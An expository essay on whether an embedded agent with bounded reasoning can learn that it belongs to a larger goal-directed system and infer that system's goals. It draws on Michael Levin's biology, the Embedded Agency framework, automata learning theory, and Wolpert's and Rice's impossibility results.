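# What an embedded agent with bounded reasoning can learn about the larger system it belongs to

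## What does it mean to be a part of a larger system that has goals?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. It is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, is smaller than they are, and has no fixed boundary between what it does and what happens to it. People in an economy are embedded agents, and so are cells in a body, if "agent" is read broadly. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an ideal reasoner could do and what limits apply to every reasoner, study embedded agents because most older models of rational choice leave them out. One question, which has also come up in biology, is whether an agent with limited time and memory can discover that it is a component of something larger and work out what the larger thing is trying to achieve.

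Near the end of Musing Mind's podcast episode *Collective Intelligence from Cells to Economies to the Cosmos with Michael Levin* (2022), host Oshan Jarow asked whether people who become parts of bigger systems might lose abilities, as single cells seem to have done when they joined into multicellular bodies. Levin, a Tufts University biologist who studies how cells cooperate to build bodies, thought evolution tends to make parts more competent, but he saw a different danger. People could be to some larger system what skin cells are to a rock climber. She rubs cells off her palms without thinking about them, and her goals, such as getting fit or impressing somebody, correspond to nothing in a skin cell's life. Levin wondered how people would detect that they were in this position, and "is it possible to know what they want?"

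In this section, "the part" means the component and "the whole" means the larger system. The part's boundary is the set of signals through which the part and everything outside it affect each other.

### The node in the cat network

Levin then imagined life as a single node in an artificial neural network, one of the many small units whose connections engineers adjust until the whole network can recognise cats. If the node were complex enough to wonder about its surroundings, it would find that some of its outputs are rewarded and others punished, and in particular that picking out eyes brings reward. For some reason, as Levin put it, "the universe loves it", but the node would have no idea what the eyes are for or what a cat is.

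He concluded that a node would be factually wrong to believe it lived in an indifferent universe, because training does shape it towards a goal. He also concluded that the node could not understand what that goal was.

The first conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Levin stipulates that the node is being trained, so his listeners know its suspicion is correct. The node observes only the rewards and punishments, which also occur in a world without a trainer. Fire, for example, burns every hand that touches it. Consistent rewards and punishments are evidence that the environment is regular, but the node would need more evidence to conclude that the environment has a goal.

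On the second conclusion, Levin guessed that the node's ignorance is permanent. "I can't prove this, but I bet", he said, that there is some theorem like Gödel's about a subsystem being unable to understand the goals of the system that contains it. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. The transcript at Musing Mind is machine-made and misspells his name as "girdle", so its exact wording deserves little weight, but Levin was clearly guessing. He gave no proof and did not state precisely what the theorem would say. He also thought there might be mathematical tools that a subsystem could use to learn at least that it is part of such a system.

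In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) proved limits on what one component of a physical system can determine about itself and about other components. They describe one corollary as an analogue of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Their theorem concerns the functions that systems compute and does not mention goals. It is related to Levin's 2022 guess but does not prove it.

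### Membership and goals

Levin leaned towards different answers to the two questions in his remark. One is about detecting membership, which means finding out that one is part of a whole that has goals. The other is about goal inference, which means working out from evidence what those goals are. The node could detect its membership but fail to infer the goals. Goal inference also doesn't require membership, since a firm's competitors often know very well what the firm is after.

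Even a cell's membership in a larger system can be hard to determine. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Adam Omary, Roy Baumeister, and Michael Levin*, Levin describes experiments on early duck embryos, which are flat discs of cells. When he scratches a disc with a needle, each island of cells starts to build its own embryo during the four or five hours before the scratches heal. Once they heal, the result is conjoined twins or triplets. Every cell in the disc is some other cell's neighbour, so its position alone doesn't determine which embryo it belongs to. Levin thinks conjoined twins often have organs on the wrong side because some cells cannot tell which side of which body they are on.

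In the same conversation, Levin is more pessimistic than he was with Jarow about whether members of a larger system can know they belong to it. He had commissioned a cartoon of two neurons talking inside a brain. One insists that the universe is mindless and nobody cares what neurons do, while the other occasionally senses, correctly, that something out there wants something from them. But Levin says people probably cannot know for sure whether they live inside some vast nervous system. He still regards the general question as empirical. Behavioural scientists can test an unusual collective as they would an animal, by giving it stimuli and looking for memory or learning. His own group once tried to train an ant colony as a unit, but did not reach a conclusion.

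That programme studies a system from the outside, whereas a neuron is part of the system it would have to study. A scientist who trains an ant colony can choose the stimuli and watch what the whole colony does, but an ant can do neither. Levin gives the example of a rat that learns that pressing a lever produces food. The cells in its foot touch the lever and the cells in its gut receive the food, so no single cell has both experiences. An experimenter can easily find that the rat has learned the association, but a cell that examined only its own history would find no trace of it.

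### When a whole counts as having a goal

Levin takes his notion of a goal from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that took shape in the 1940s. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because it measures the temperature, compares it with a set value and acts when the two differ. In Levin's usage, a system cares about a state if it will spend energy to reach that state rather than another, whether or not the system is conscious.

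The practical way to test whether a system has a goal is to push it off course and see whether it finds another way to the same end. Levin's laboratory makes tadpoles with scrambled facial organs, and the animals have corrected the arrangement by the time they become frogs. Many systems produce complicated patterns because their parts follow simple rules, but Levin does not count that as pursuing a goal. *Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 paper on goal-directedness in biology, builds on the same idea, using the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. The paper treats a collection of components as an agent when they work together well enough to achieve goals that differ in scale or kind from the components' own.

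A system has a goal to the degree that treating its behaviour as the pursuit of some outcome explains and predicts that behaviour well. This excludes trivial cases, such as a stone rolling down a hillside. A ledge would stop the stone, and saying that it seeks the valley predicts nothing beyond what its weight and the slope already predict.

The definition requires an observer to do the explaining and predicting, and Levin welcomes this. In his *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the degree of a system's agency depends on the observer who wants to predict and control it. The subunits "know nothing of the higher problem space" in which the whole operates, and from their level there appears to be only physics. In an example Levin gave Jarow, a person shrunk to the size of a cell and put inside a frog embryo would see cells wandering about, dying and missing their targets, never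 the same way twice. He doubts that she would ever guess that the process ends in a correctly formed animal.

Observers can check whether "these cells are building a frog" predicts the outcome better than a rival description, so goals need not be as subjective as they can sound. But observers differ in whether they can think of the description at all, and a part of the system is usually poorly placed to do so.

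Scale makes the part's position worse, because a part with small goals may be unable even to formulate a large one. Levin compares agents by how far their largest goals reach in space and time. A bacterium deals with the sugar concentration immediately around it. A dog will never care about what happens three months from now, two towns away, whereas people worry about financial markets over the next century.

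Levin's earlier paper *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) makes it harder to separate the question of membership from the question of goals. It proposes that goals fix the boundary of an individual, so that the self is the set of parts that operate towards specific goal states. If so, a part cannot establish that it belongs to a whole while knowing nothing about the whole's goals. It would at least need evidence that its own activity serves some goal. Mathematics might still reveal membership without revealing the goal, but only if one can show that a goal exists without showing which goal it is.

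### Policies, priors and unfinished sums

The terms "policy" and "utility function" help describe the part's situation more exactly. A clerk in a windowless room, for example, receives forms through one slot and sends them out through another, and has never learned what the organisation does. Her policy is the rule that gives her action for every history of observations, which might be to stamp any signed form and return the rest. A utility function represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome. If the organisation is an insurer that ranks its years purely by profit, its utility function can be its annual profit.

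Her prior is the probability that she gives each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. She might start with 50 per cent for an insurance company and 50 per cent for a tax office. The hypotheses together with their probabilities make up her world-model. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising it. Suppose a form mentions a broken leg, and one form in five would do so at an insurer against one in fifty at a tax office. The clerk multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what she saw, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

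$$P(\text{insurer} \mid \text{leg}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.02} \approx 0.91$$

Bounded reasoning is reasoning with limited time and memory, so an agent never works out some consequences of what it knows. The clerk knows how to multiply, and the rules of multiplication determine the product of any two forty-digit numbers, but she cannot calculate it in ten seconds. Receiving more forms through the slot would not help her. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not account for this kind of ignorance, because it requires the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, and an agent that has not finished the calculation does not have that probability.

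### Alexei and Emmy

The two slots make the clerk's situation simpler than that of a real part. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game it might be, so he is uncertain only about which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him dualistic because they stand outside their environment and exchange only actions and observations with it.

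The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At step *k* it chooses its action by the formula

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that could be the environment, and *U* is the computer that runs it. The last sum covers every program that would produce the observations *o* and rewards *r* in response to the actions *a*. The prior weights each program by its length ℓ(*q*) in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step *m*. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best action at each step. AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses, because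 it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable.

Emmy, the example agent in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency", lives in the world she is trying to affect. They name four features that make her position hard. She has no well-defined channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. They warn that these features overlap. For example, a world much larger than Emmy might contain copies of her, and then it is no longer obvious which actions count as hers.

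Levin's node is somewhere between the two. It has definite inputs and outputs, which are its connections to other nodes. But engineers train it by altering those connections directly, whereas the game never rewires Alexei.

Demski and Garrabrant use the four features to divide the subject into four problem areas. Decision theory is about how Emmy can choose the best action when her choice is itself a fact about the world and she will take only one of the options. Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than what they describe, and both of Levin's questions fall mainly in this area. Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, which then has to learn the goals of its less intelligent and inconsistent maker. This is also goal inference, but the goals belong to a maker rather than to a larger system. In subsystem alignment, Emmy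 is herself the larger system and has to worry about parts of her that pursue their own goals. Levin describes cancer in much the same way, as cells that lose their electrical connection to their neighbours, go back to small, amoeba-like goals and treat the rest of the body as their environment.

Of the four features, Emmy's size bears most directly on Levin's conjecture. Bayesian reasoning starts from a collection of possible worlds and rules out those that clash with the evidence, but Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate candidate. This does not prove the conjecture, because a part that is too small to model the whole may still be able to know the whole's goal. A goal can be much shorter to describe than the system that pursues it. "Recognise cats" takes two words, while the network that does it may have millions of connections, and the clerk can know that her employer wants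 profit without modelling the whole firm. The node cannot know its network's goal because it has no concept of a cat, and whether it could ever acquire one depends on what crosses its boundary as well as on how much it can store.

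## What can a part learn by testing what lies beyond its boundary?

Besides waiting for signals, a part can send something across its boundary and watch what comes back, as the clerk would if she returned a signed form unstamped to see whether anybody complained. To the part, everything outside its boundary is what engineers call a black box, because the part can choose the inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside.

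In his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what such tests can establish about a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. At every step the machine shows an output that depends on its current state, takes an input, and moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the input. Moore proved that no finite series of tests can determine which machine is being tested. For any machine and any such series, some other machine would give exactly the same results but behave differently later.

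Suppose one box outputs 0 forever, and another outputs 0 for 100 steps and then 1 at step 101. An experimenter who stops after 100 steps sees only zeros from either box. She can tell these two apart by waiting one more step, but a third box might first output 1 at step 102, and a similar box is possible for every later step.

### A limit on the number of states

The box that changes at step 101 needs at least 101 states, because it has to count the steps. If the experimenter knows that her box has at most 100 states and that its inputs make no difference, she can conclude from 100 zeros in a row that it will always output 0. Either the box has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop of zeros forever, or it has passed through all 100 of its states and every one outputs 0.

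Moore proved more general results for machines that do respond to their inputs. Suppose a machine has *n* states, and some series of inputs can tell any two of them apart. Then a series of at most *n* − 2 inputs is enough for each pair. To see why, sort the states into groups by their current output, which gives at least two groups. Then split any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeat until a round changes nothing. After that, longer tests could not separate any more states. Each round before that adds at least one group, and there can be at most *n* groups, so the splitting takes at most *n* − 2 rounds. Moore also showed that a single experiment of at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 steps, or 4,950 steps for a machine with a hundred states, can establish which state the machine is in when the experiment ends.

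But to plan these experiments, the experimenter needs the machine's diagram, the full list of which state follows which. A part would have to discover the diagram first. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), Rivest and Schapire credit E. Mark Gold with showing in 1972 that a learner can do this in finite time if it knows the number of states and can return the machine to its starting state.

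Learning by testing can take impractically long even when the time needed is finite. The standard hard case is the combination lock, which Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, describe as a machine with *n* states that outputs 0 until the learner enters one particular series of *n* inputs. With two possible inputs and a hundred states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years, and until the learner enters the right one, the lock looks exactly like a box that always outputs 0. Dana Angluin used such locks in 1981 to prove that no method of exact learning is fast on every automaton if the learner can use only its own tests.

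### Teachers, resets and random walks

Angluin's later algorithm, from *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), avoids the difficulty by giving the learner a teacher. The learner can ask what the machine would output after any series of inputs from its starting state. It can also propose a complete diagram, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a series of inputs for which the diagram predicts the wrong output.

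The learner keeps a list of input series that lead to states it knows are different, along with the follow-up tests that tell those states apart. It can propose a diagram once extending any listed series by one more input always leads to a state that behaves like one already listed. Each counterexample exposes at least one state the learner had missed, so a machine with *n* states takes at most *n* proposals. The total number of questions is polynomial in *n* and in the length of the longest counterexample, so it does not double with every added state.

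The teacher helps the learner a lot. If the learner proposes that a combination lock always outputs 0, the only counterexample the teacher can give contains the combination. The algorithm also depends on a reset, since the learner has to try each series of inputs from the same starting state. A part has no such teacher and cannot restart the world. An unexpected event can serve as a counterexample, because it proves that the part's model is wrong somewhere, but no event can prove that the model is right.

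Rivest and Schapire removed the need for a reset in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1989). A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs always reveal which state the machine has ended up in. For example, suppose a button lights a lamp on every third press, and a newcomer who doesn't know where it is in the cycle presses it twice. If the lamp lights on the second press, it will take three more presses to light it again. If it lights on the first, it will take two more, and if it stays dark, one more. Whenever she repeats the double press and sees the same result, she knows she is back in the same state and can begin her next test from there.

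The learner starts without a homing sequence and has to work one out as it goes. Rivest and Schapire proved that their algorithm produces a correct description with probability 1 − δ, for any small δ the user picks. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the machine, the length of the longest counterexample and log(1/δ). The algorithm still needs a teacher, except on permutation automata, in which no input sends two different states to the same one, so every move is reversible.

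A learner that cannot reset the system it is studying can permanently lose access to part of it when moves are irreversible. Rivest and Schapire note that such a learner will sooner or later enter a region of states it cannot leave, and can then learn only about that region. If the clerk is dismissed for her experiments with the stamp, she will learn nothing more about the firm.

Ron and Rubinfeld's learner needs neither the reset nor the teacher. It makes one continuous walk through the machine, choosing some of its moves at random. It must be given an upper limit on the machine's cover time, which is the number of random steps that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state from any starting point. Its running time is polynomial in the cover time, and a version of the algorithm works even when a fixed fraction of the outputs are wrong. Combination locks have an enormous cover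 time, so the algorithm takes too long on them. The learner also cannot efficiently tell whether it faces a lock, because a lock with a hundred states looks the same to it as a box with a single state, whose cover time is 1. The limit on the cover time therefore has to come from a source other than the tests.

They did without a teacher partly because they were interested in repeated games, where an opponent need not correct a player's mistakes. If the opponent follows a rule that a finite automaton could carry out, a player who learns that automaton can work out the most profitable cycle of moves to force on it. A part trying to get the most out of its surroundings is in much the same situation.

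A part that only watches its surroundings has a harder time learning about them than one that experiments. Finding an automaton with at most *n* states that fits a given record of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. Rivest and Schapire conclude from this and related results that experiments are indispensable. However, these results describe the worst case, in which the surroundings are hard to learn by bad luck or by design. Ron and Rubinfeld cite later work in which a passive learner does well on typical automata, whose states have randomly chosen outputs.

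### Large systems with few distinct tests

All these costs grow with the number of states, which seems to rule out any part much smaller than its whole. Rivest and Schapire found an exception. They define a test as a series of actions followed by one observation, and they treat two tests as equivalent if they give the same result from every state. The number of groups of equivalent tests is the machine's diversity. For a machine with |*Q*| states and diversity *D*,

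$$\log_2 |Q| \le D \le 2^{|Q|}$$

so the diversity can be far smaller than the number of states, although it can also be far larger.

In one of their examples, a robot sees only the leftmost bit of a ring of *n* bits and can rotate the ring or flip the bit it sees. The ring has 2ⁿ states but a diversity of only 2*n*, one test for each bit and one for its opposite. A ten-bit ring therefore has 1,024 states but only 20 tests. If the robot knows the current result of each test and how each action turns one test into another, it can predict everything it will observe. Their program inferred the structure of an automaton based on Rubik's Cube, with about 10¹⁹ states, after visiting about one in every 10¹⁴ of them. This took around two minutes on a DEC MicroVAX, a small computer of the 1980s.

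This weakens the argument from size. Emmy cannot store a list of everything her world might be doing, but she does not need one if that world is regular enough. The Cube, however, is extremely regular, and all its moves are reversible. The model also covers only what the learner could observe after some series of actions. If two states of the whole never lead to different signals at the boundary, no test from inside can tell them apart.

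### A physical version of the limit

Moore's experimenter stands outside her machine, and nothing in his theory limits how large she is. Fields and colleagues wanted a limit that also applies to an observer made of the same physics as what she observes, including when she observes herself. They divide a finite world *U* into a system *S* and its environment *E*, and write

$$H_U = H_S + H_E + H_{SE}$$

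where each *H* is a Hamiltonian, the operator that gives a system's energy and governs how it changes over time. The first two terms describe what goes on within each side and the last describes the interaction between them. Fields and colleagues assume that this interaction is weak enough to leave most of each side uninvolved, and that the two sides are not entangled, so that each has a state of its own.

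They place a boundary of *N* qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, between *S* and *E*. The boundary is mathematical and need not correspond to any physical surface. The two sides take turns setting the qubits for the other to measure, and each measurement gives one of two values. Everything *S* learns about *E* must come through these *N* bits.

A measurement also needs a standard. A length means little without something like a metre stick to compare it with, and a physical system has to carry its own standards. Physicists call a standard that is itself a quantum system a quantum reference frame. For the purposes of the theorem, it helps to think of a frame as a processor inside *S* that reads some of the bits on the boundary and responds to them by a fixed rule. The frame's size is the number of two-valued elements that it takes to build it. Theorem 1 has four clauses:

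1. A system cannot use a frame to determine that frame's own size, the number of bits it reads, or its complete rule for turning inputs into outputs.
2. It cannot use the frame to determine any of these things about its other frames.
3. It cannot use the frame to determine the size or the rule of a frame in any other system, up to and including its whole environment.
4. If a system consists of two components, neither component can determine the size or the rule of the other's frames.

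The first clause is proved by counting a frame's elements. A frame that reads *m* bits must be built from *M* elements, and *M* exceeds *m* for any frame of interest because the frame has to relate the bits to one another as well as receive them. It therefore never has access to enough bits to count its own elements. According to the argument, a frame that cannot count its elements cannot specify how it is built, and so cannot specify its own rule. The remaining clauses are about access. One frame does not reach all the bits that another frame reads, and a system cannot measure states beyond its boundary.

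The counting argument is less decisive than it looks. A frame that reads ten bits and has a thousand elements cannot inspect them all in one reading, but it could receive the correct count from outside, because ten bits can encode any number up to 1,023. And a system that reads its boundary repeatedly will eventually collect far more than *m* bits. Moore's theorem gives firmer support, because it holds for any finite number of tests, and Fields and colleagues point out that their own theorem also follows from it for classical systems. They add that even a copy of a frame's program would not in general be enough, because of Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can decide about programs.

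It follows that one component cannot switch another from a specific frame to one of its own choosing, because it cannot establish which frame the other started in. Components influence each other all the time, but on this account none of them has exact control. It also follows that a component cannot detect the changes of context that switch another component between frames. It can learn from the statistics that the other's behaviour depends on context, but not what counts as a different context for the other component.

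The last corollary is that every physical system will receive some inputs that its model did not predict. Extra layers of self-monitoring will not change this, because a layer that supervises another is also a component observing another across a boundary. The theorem therefore applies to it, and to any layer that supervises it in turn. Fields and colleagues consider whether the errors could shrink to nothing over time under the free energy principle, a theory in which systems that persist do so by reducing their prediction errors. In their model, *S* and *E* approach perfect prediction only as they become entangled, at which point they are no longer separate systems.

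They get their analogue of Gödel's theorem from this corollary by reading "received" as "true" and "predicted" as "provable". The parallel is loose, since they never construct a self-referential statement, the central step in Gödel's proof.

### What the theorem leaves open

Fields and colleagues conclude from these results that self-knowledge is fundamentally confabulatory, and that systems cannot test their models of themselves against observation. The second conclusion follows if "test" means "confirm completely", but a test can also refute a model. A single output of 1 refutes the hypothesis that a box always outputs 0, and a swimmer who believes she can hold her breath for five minutes can find out she is wrong.

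The theorem limits what a system can determine through its frames, that is, by measurement alone. The successful learners in the work on automata all had something more, such as a teacher or a known limit on the machine's size. Similarly, Fields and colleagues allow that systems can have heuristic models of themselves, rules of thumb that work without being complete, provided that the environment supervises the learning.

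A part that wants to know whether it belongs to a whole needs much less than a complete function. Go back to the box that has output a hundred zeros. Suppose the experimenter began with a probability of one half that it outputs 0 for ever, and spread the other half over all the steps at which a first 1 could appear, giving step *k* a probability of 1/(2*k*(*k* + 1)). The delays longer than 100 steps then had a total prior of 1/202, and after the hundred zeros

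$$P(\text{always } 0 \mid 100 \text{ zeros}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/202} = \frac{101}{102} \approx 0.99$$

Moore's theorem still holds, and infinitely many rival boxes fit the evidence, but their combined probability is about one per cent. That figure depends heavily on her prior. If she had put all of the second half of her probability on delays longer than 100 steps, she would still have been at fifty-fifty after seeing the zeros.

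The clerk could use the same reasoning on the question of membership. Suppose she gives a probability of only 1 per cent to the idea that her room belongs to an organisation that monitors her work and corrects it. On ten days, which she picks by rolling dice, she holds the forms back. A monitoring organisation would send a reminder six times in ten, she thinks, while something like a reminder would turn up by chance one time in ten. If reminders follow on six of the ten days, the evidence favours the organisation by a factor of

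$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.1}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.9}\right)^{4} \approx 1{,}820$$

and her 1 per cent becomes about 95 per cent. She has learned nothing about how many people work there or what rules they follow. The dice matter, because otherwise some outside event, such as a busy season, might cause both her delays and the reminders.

But she has compared only two explanations. A simple timer connected to the outgoing slot would also produce reminders whenever she was late. She could use Levin's test for a goal to tell a timer from a purpose, by blocking the slot through which the reminders arrive. If somebody then knocks on the door, the timer becomes a much worse explanation, because the correction has come by a different route.

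This experiment also requires the clerk to know which changes she made herself, and many parts of real systems lack that ability. Fields and colleagues give the example of gene regulatory networks, the sets of genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell. These networks receive only a coarse summary of the cell's condition, through a few chemical messengers, and cannot tell whether a change came from outside or from the cell itself. Similarly, immune cells respond to a molecule's shape whatever its source, which is why they sometimes attack their own body.

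## What does self-reference make impossible to infer?

Suppose the clerk does know which changes are her own, and also knows every rule the firm follows. Some of her predictions can still fail. Imagine a lamp in her room that either lights up at six o'clock or stays dark, and a board on which she has to write her prediction at five. The board is wired to the lamp so that the lamp does the opposite of what she writes.

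Suppose an observer and a lamp belong to the same system. Each evening she announces what the lamp will do, and the lamp is built to do the opposite. She is always wrong, and more observation would not help, because she already knows exactly how the lamp works. This is the simplest diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case a predictor must get wrong by making the outcome depend on the prediction.

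Once the clerk has written "lit" on the board, she knows that the lamp will stay dark, but she can't write that prediction there. The argument covers only predictions that the whole system reacts to, so its scope depends on how much of the part the system can read. The clerk can keep a correct prediction in her head, but a node in a neural network may have nowhere to keep one, because engineers can read every value it holds and make the rest of the network respond to it.

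### A device that cannot infer its own answer

Somebody wired the lamp to make the clerk's prediction wrong, but Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, showed that a predictor fails on some questions even when nothing around it is set up to make it fail. He starts from the fact that anyone who makes a prediction is inside the universe the prediction is about. Let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering the whole of space and time. A history determines the weather as well as which question a forecaster asks and what she answers.

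An inference device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X* gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and takes each value in at least one history. Wolpert argues that observing, predicting, remembering and controlling all share this structure.

Now take any quantity Γ with at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value γ, it has a setup *x* such that in every history *u* with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

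$$Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For every question of the form "is it γ?", the device can be set up so that its answer is certain to be right.

A minimal example in Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, has only three possible histories. With labels for a weather forecast added, it looks like this:

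| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 correctly answers "will it be clear?" in both histories where it occurs. Setup 2 correctly answers "will it be cloudy?", but only because it never occurs on a cloudy day. The definition counts this as a success, although few people would credit a forecaster for it, and it even counts answers that are right by accident. This leniency makes the impossibility results stronger, since a device that fails this test would also fail a stricter one.

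Every device fails the test for at least one quantity, namely its own answer. Let Γ be *Y*. One of the questions is then "is your answer no?" The correct reply is yes when the answer is no, and no when the answer is yes, so it always equals −*Y*(*u*). A setup that made the device certain to be right would need

$$Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

in every history where that setup occurs. But *Y*(*u*) is either 1 or −1, and neither equals its own negative. No setup works, so the device does not infer *Y*. The opposite question, "is your answer yes?", is no trouble at all, because either reply is correct.

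A question that seems to be about the physical world can amount to asking a computer whether its own answer is no. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe gives its answer at eleven. Each state the universe could be in at eleven with "yes" on the computer's display leads, by the laws of physics, to a state at noon. Suppose the computer is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of those noon states. The universe will be outside the set exactly when the computer has answered no.

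Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee everything. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and it holds even in a finite universe and for computers more powerful than any engineers could build.

Wolpert's result holds even if the device answers after the event, and even if someone has stored the correct answer in its program. This limit therefore differs from the one in Moore's theorem, where the experimenter lacks data. Wolpert's device can have all the data it needs and still fail, because its single output is both its answer and the subject of the question.

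Wolpert also proved that for every quantity, some device can infer it, so a second forecaster could correctly report the first one's answer. But a team of Laplace's intellects, with an overseer that assigns each question to the right one, would still leave a gap, because the team and its overseer together form a single device, which cannot infer its own answer either.

The proof also doesn't require the device to represent itself. Wolpert points out that inference devices have no capacity for self-reference. The self-reference is in the question, so the same limit applies to a part of the system whether or not it thinks about itself.

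### Two devices that try to infer each other

One device infers another if it infers the other's answer. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. He proved that two distinguishable devices cannot weakly infer each other.

The proof takes only a few lines. If Bob can infer Alice, he has a setup that correctly answers "is Alice's answer yes?", which makes his answer equal to hers. If Alice can infer Bob, she has a setup that correctly answers "is Bob's answer no?", which makes her answer the opposite of his. Since they are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history

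$$Y_{\text{Bob}} = Y_{\text{Alice}} = -Y_{\text{Bob}}$$

which is impossible. It follows that in any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

The theorem depends on the two devices being distinguishable. Suppose a single switch sets up both. When it is up, each device has to indicate whether the other's answer is yes, and their answers always agree. When it is down, each has to indicate whether the other's answer is no, and their answers always differ. Bob and Alice then infer each other perfectly, because the combination of setups that caused the contradiction never occurs.

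A part and its whole may well not be distinguishable, because the strengths of a node's connections are among the settings of the whole network, so fixing the network's setup also fixes the node's. If so, the theorem does not rule out that they can infer each other. It fits two separate components of a whole better than a component and the whole.

Another of Wolpert's theorems concerns a more demanding kind of inference. One device *strongly infers* another if it can force the other into any setup and also correctly answer any question about the result. For example, an engineer strongly infers a node if she can configure it at will and always say what it will then output. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Strong inference is transitive, so if Bob strongly inferred Alice and Alice strongly inferred Bob, Bob would strongly infer himself.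 He would then also weakly infer himself, which no device can do.

So a node cannot have as complete a command over its engineer as the engineer has over it. This limit still allows the node to infer a great deal about the engineer, perhaps including what she wants.

### Can a procedure tell what a program is for?

So far the part has had to work from signals. Even if it had the complete program that the whole runs, it might not be able to work out the whole's goal by analysing the program's text.

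Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program does and not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can take the text of an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether the program has it.

Suppose the goal G is to bring a room to 20 degrees eventually, and a checker can determine whether any given program pursues G. For any program *P*, we can write a new program that first runs *P* without touching the heating and then, if *P* finishes, runs an ordinary heating program that pursues G. The new program heats the room if *P* finishes and leaves it cold if *P* runs forever. Applying the checker to the new program would therefore reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every *P*, so the checker cannot exist.

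The theorem applies to goals because they are a matter of how a system behaves. It does not apply to facts about a program's text, such as whether a thermostat's program contains the number 20, which anyone can check. It does apply to whether that number affects the room, because that depends on the thermostat's behaviour.

However, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a part learning whether its whole pursues G. The theorem rules out a method that works on every possible program, but the part has only one program to understand. That program either pursues G or it doesn't, so one of two trivial procedures, "always print yes" and "always print no", gives the right answer. The part still has to find out which, and it may be able to do so by reading the program and reasoning about it, as programmers often do when they prove facts about particular programs.

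Limits on time or memory also make some of these questions answerable in principle. To find out whether a program heats the room within its first million steps, one can run it for a million steps and look. The same method works for any machine with a known, finite number of states, like the box that had at most 100. This can take an impractically long time, since a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a real whole with finite memory is a machine of this kind, so the obstacle for the part is the amount of calculation required.

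### A program that knows its own text

Even so, a computer program can contain a full description of itself. A full description of the clerk's room seems to require a description of that description, and so on without end, but Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that programs can avoid this regress.

The trick also works in English. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

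An instruction can tell a reader how to produce a copy of that same instruction. It does this by containing the same phrase twice, once as a command to follow and once as text to copy, so it can reproduce its whole text without containing an infinite series of smaller copies.

Kleene's theorem generalises this. Take any computable procedure *f* that works on the text of a program and some further input. Then there is a program *n* such that, for every input *x*,

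$$\text{output of } n \text{ on } x = f(n, x)$$

The program *n* does whatever *f* would do if given the text of *n*. It can therefore measure its own length, search itself for errors or run a copy of itself on different data.

Kleene's theorem is consistent with the theorem of Fields and colleagues, by which a system cannot use a reference frame to determine that frame's complete rule. A program of Kleene's kind has its own text because of how it is built, not because it measured itself. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists, but this does not help cells or clerks that were built differently and have to learn about themselves by looking.

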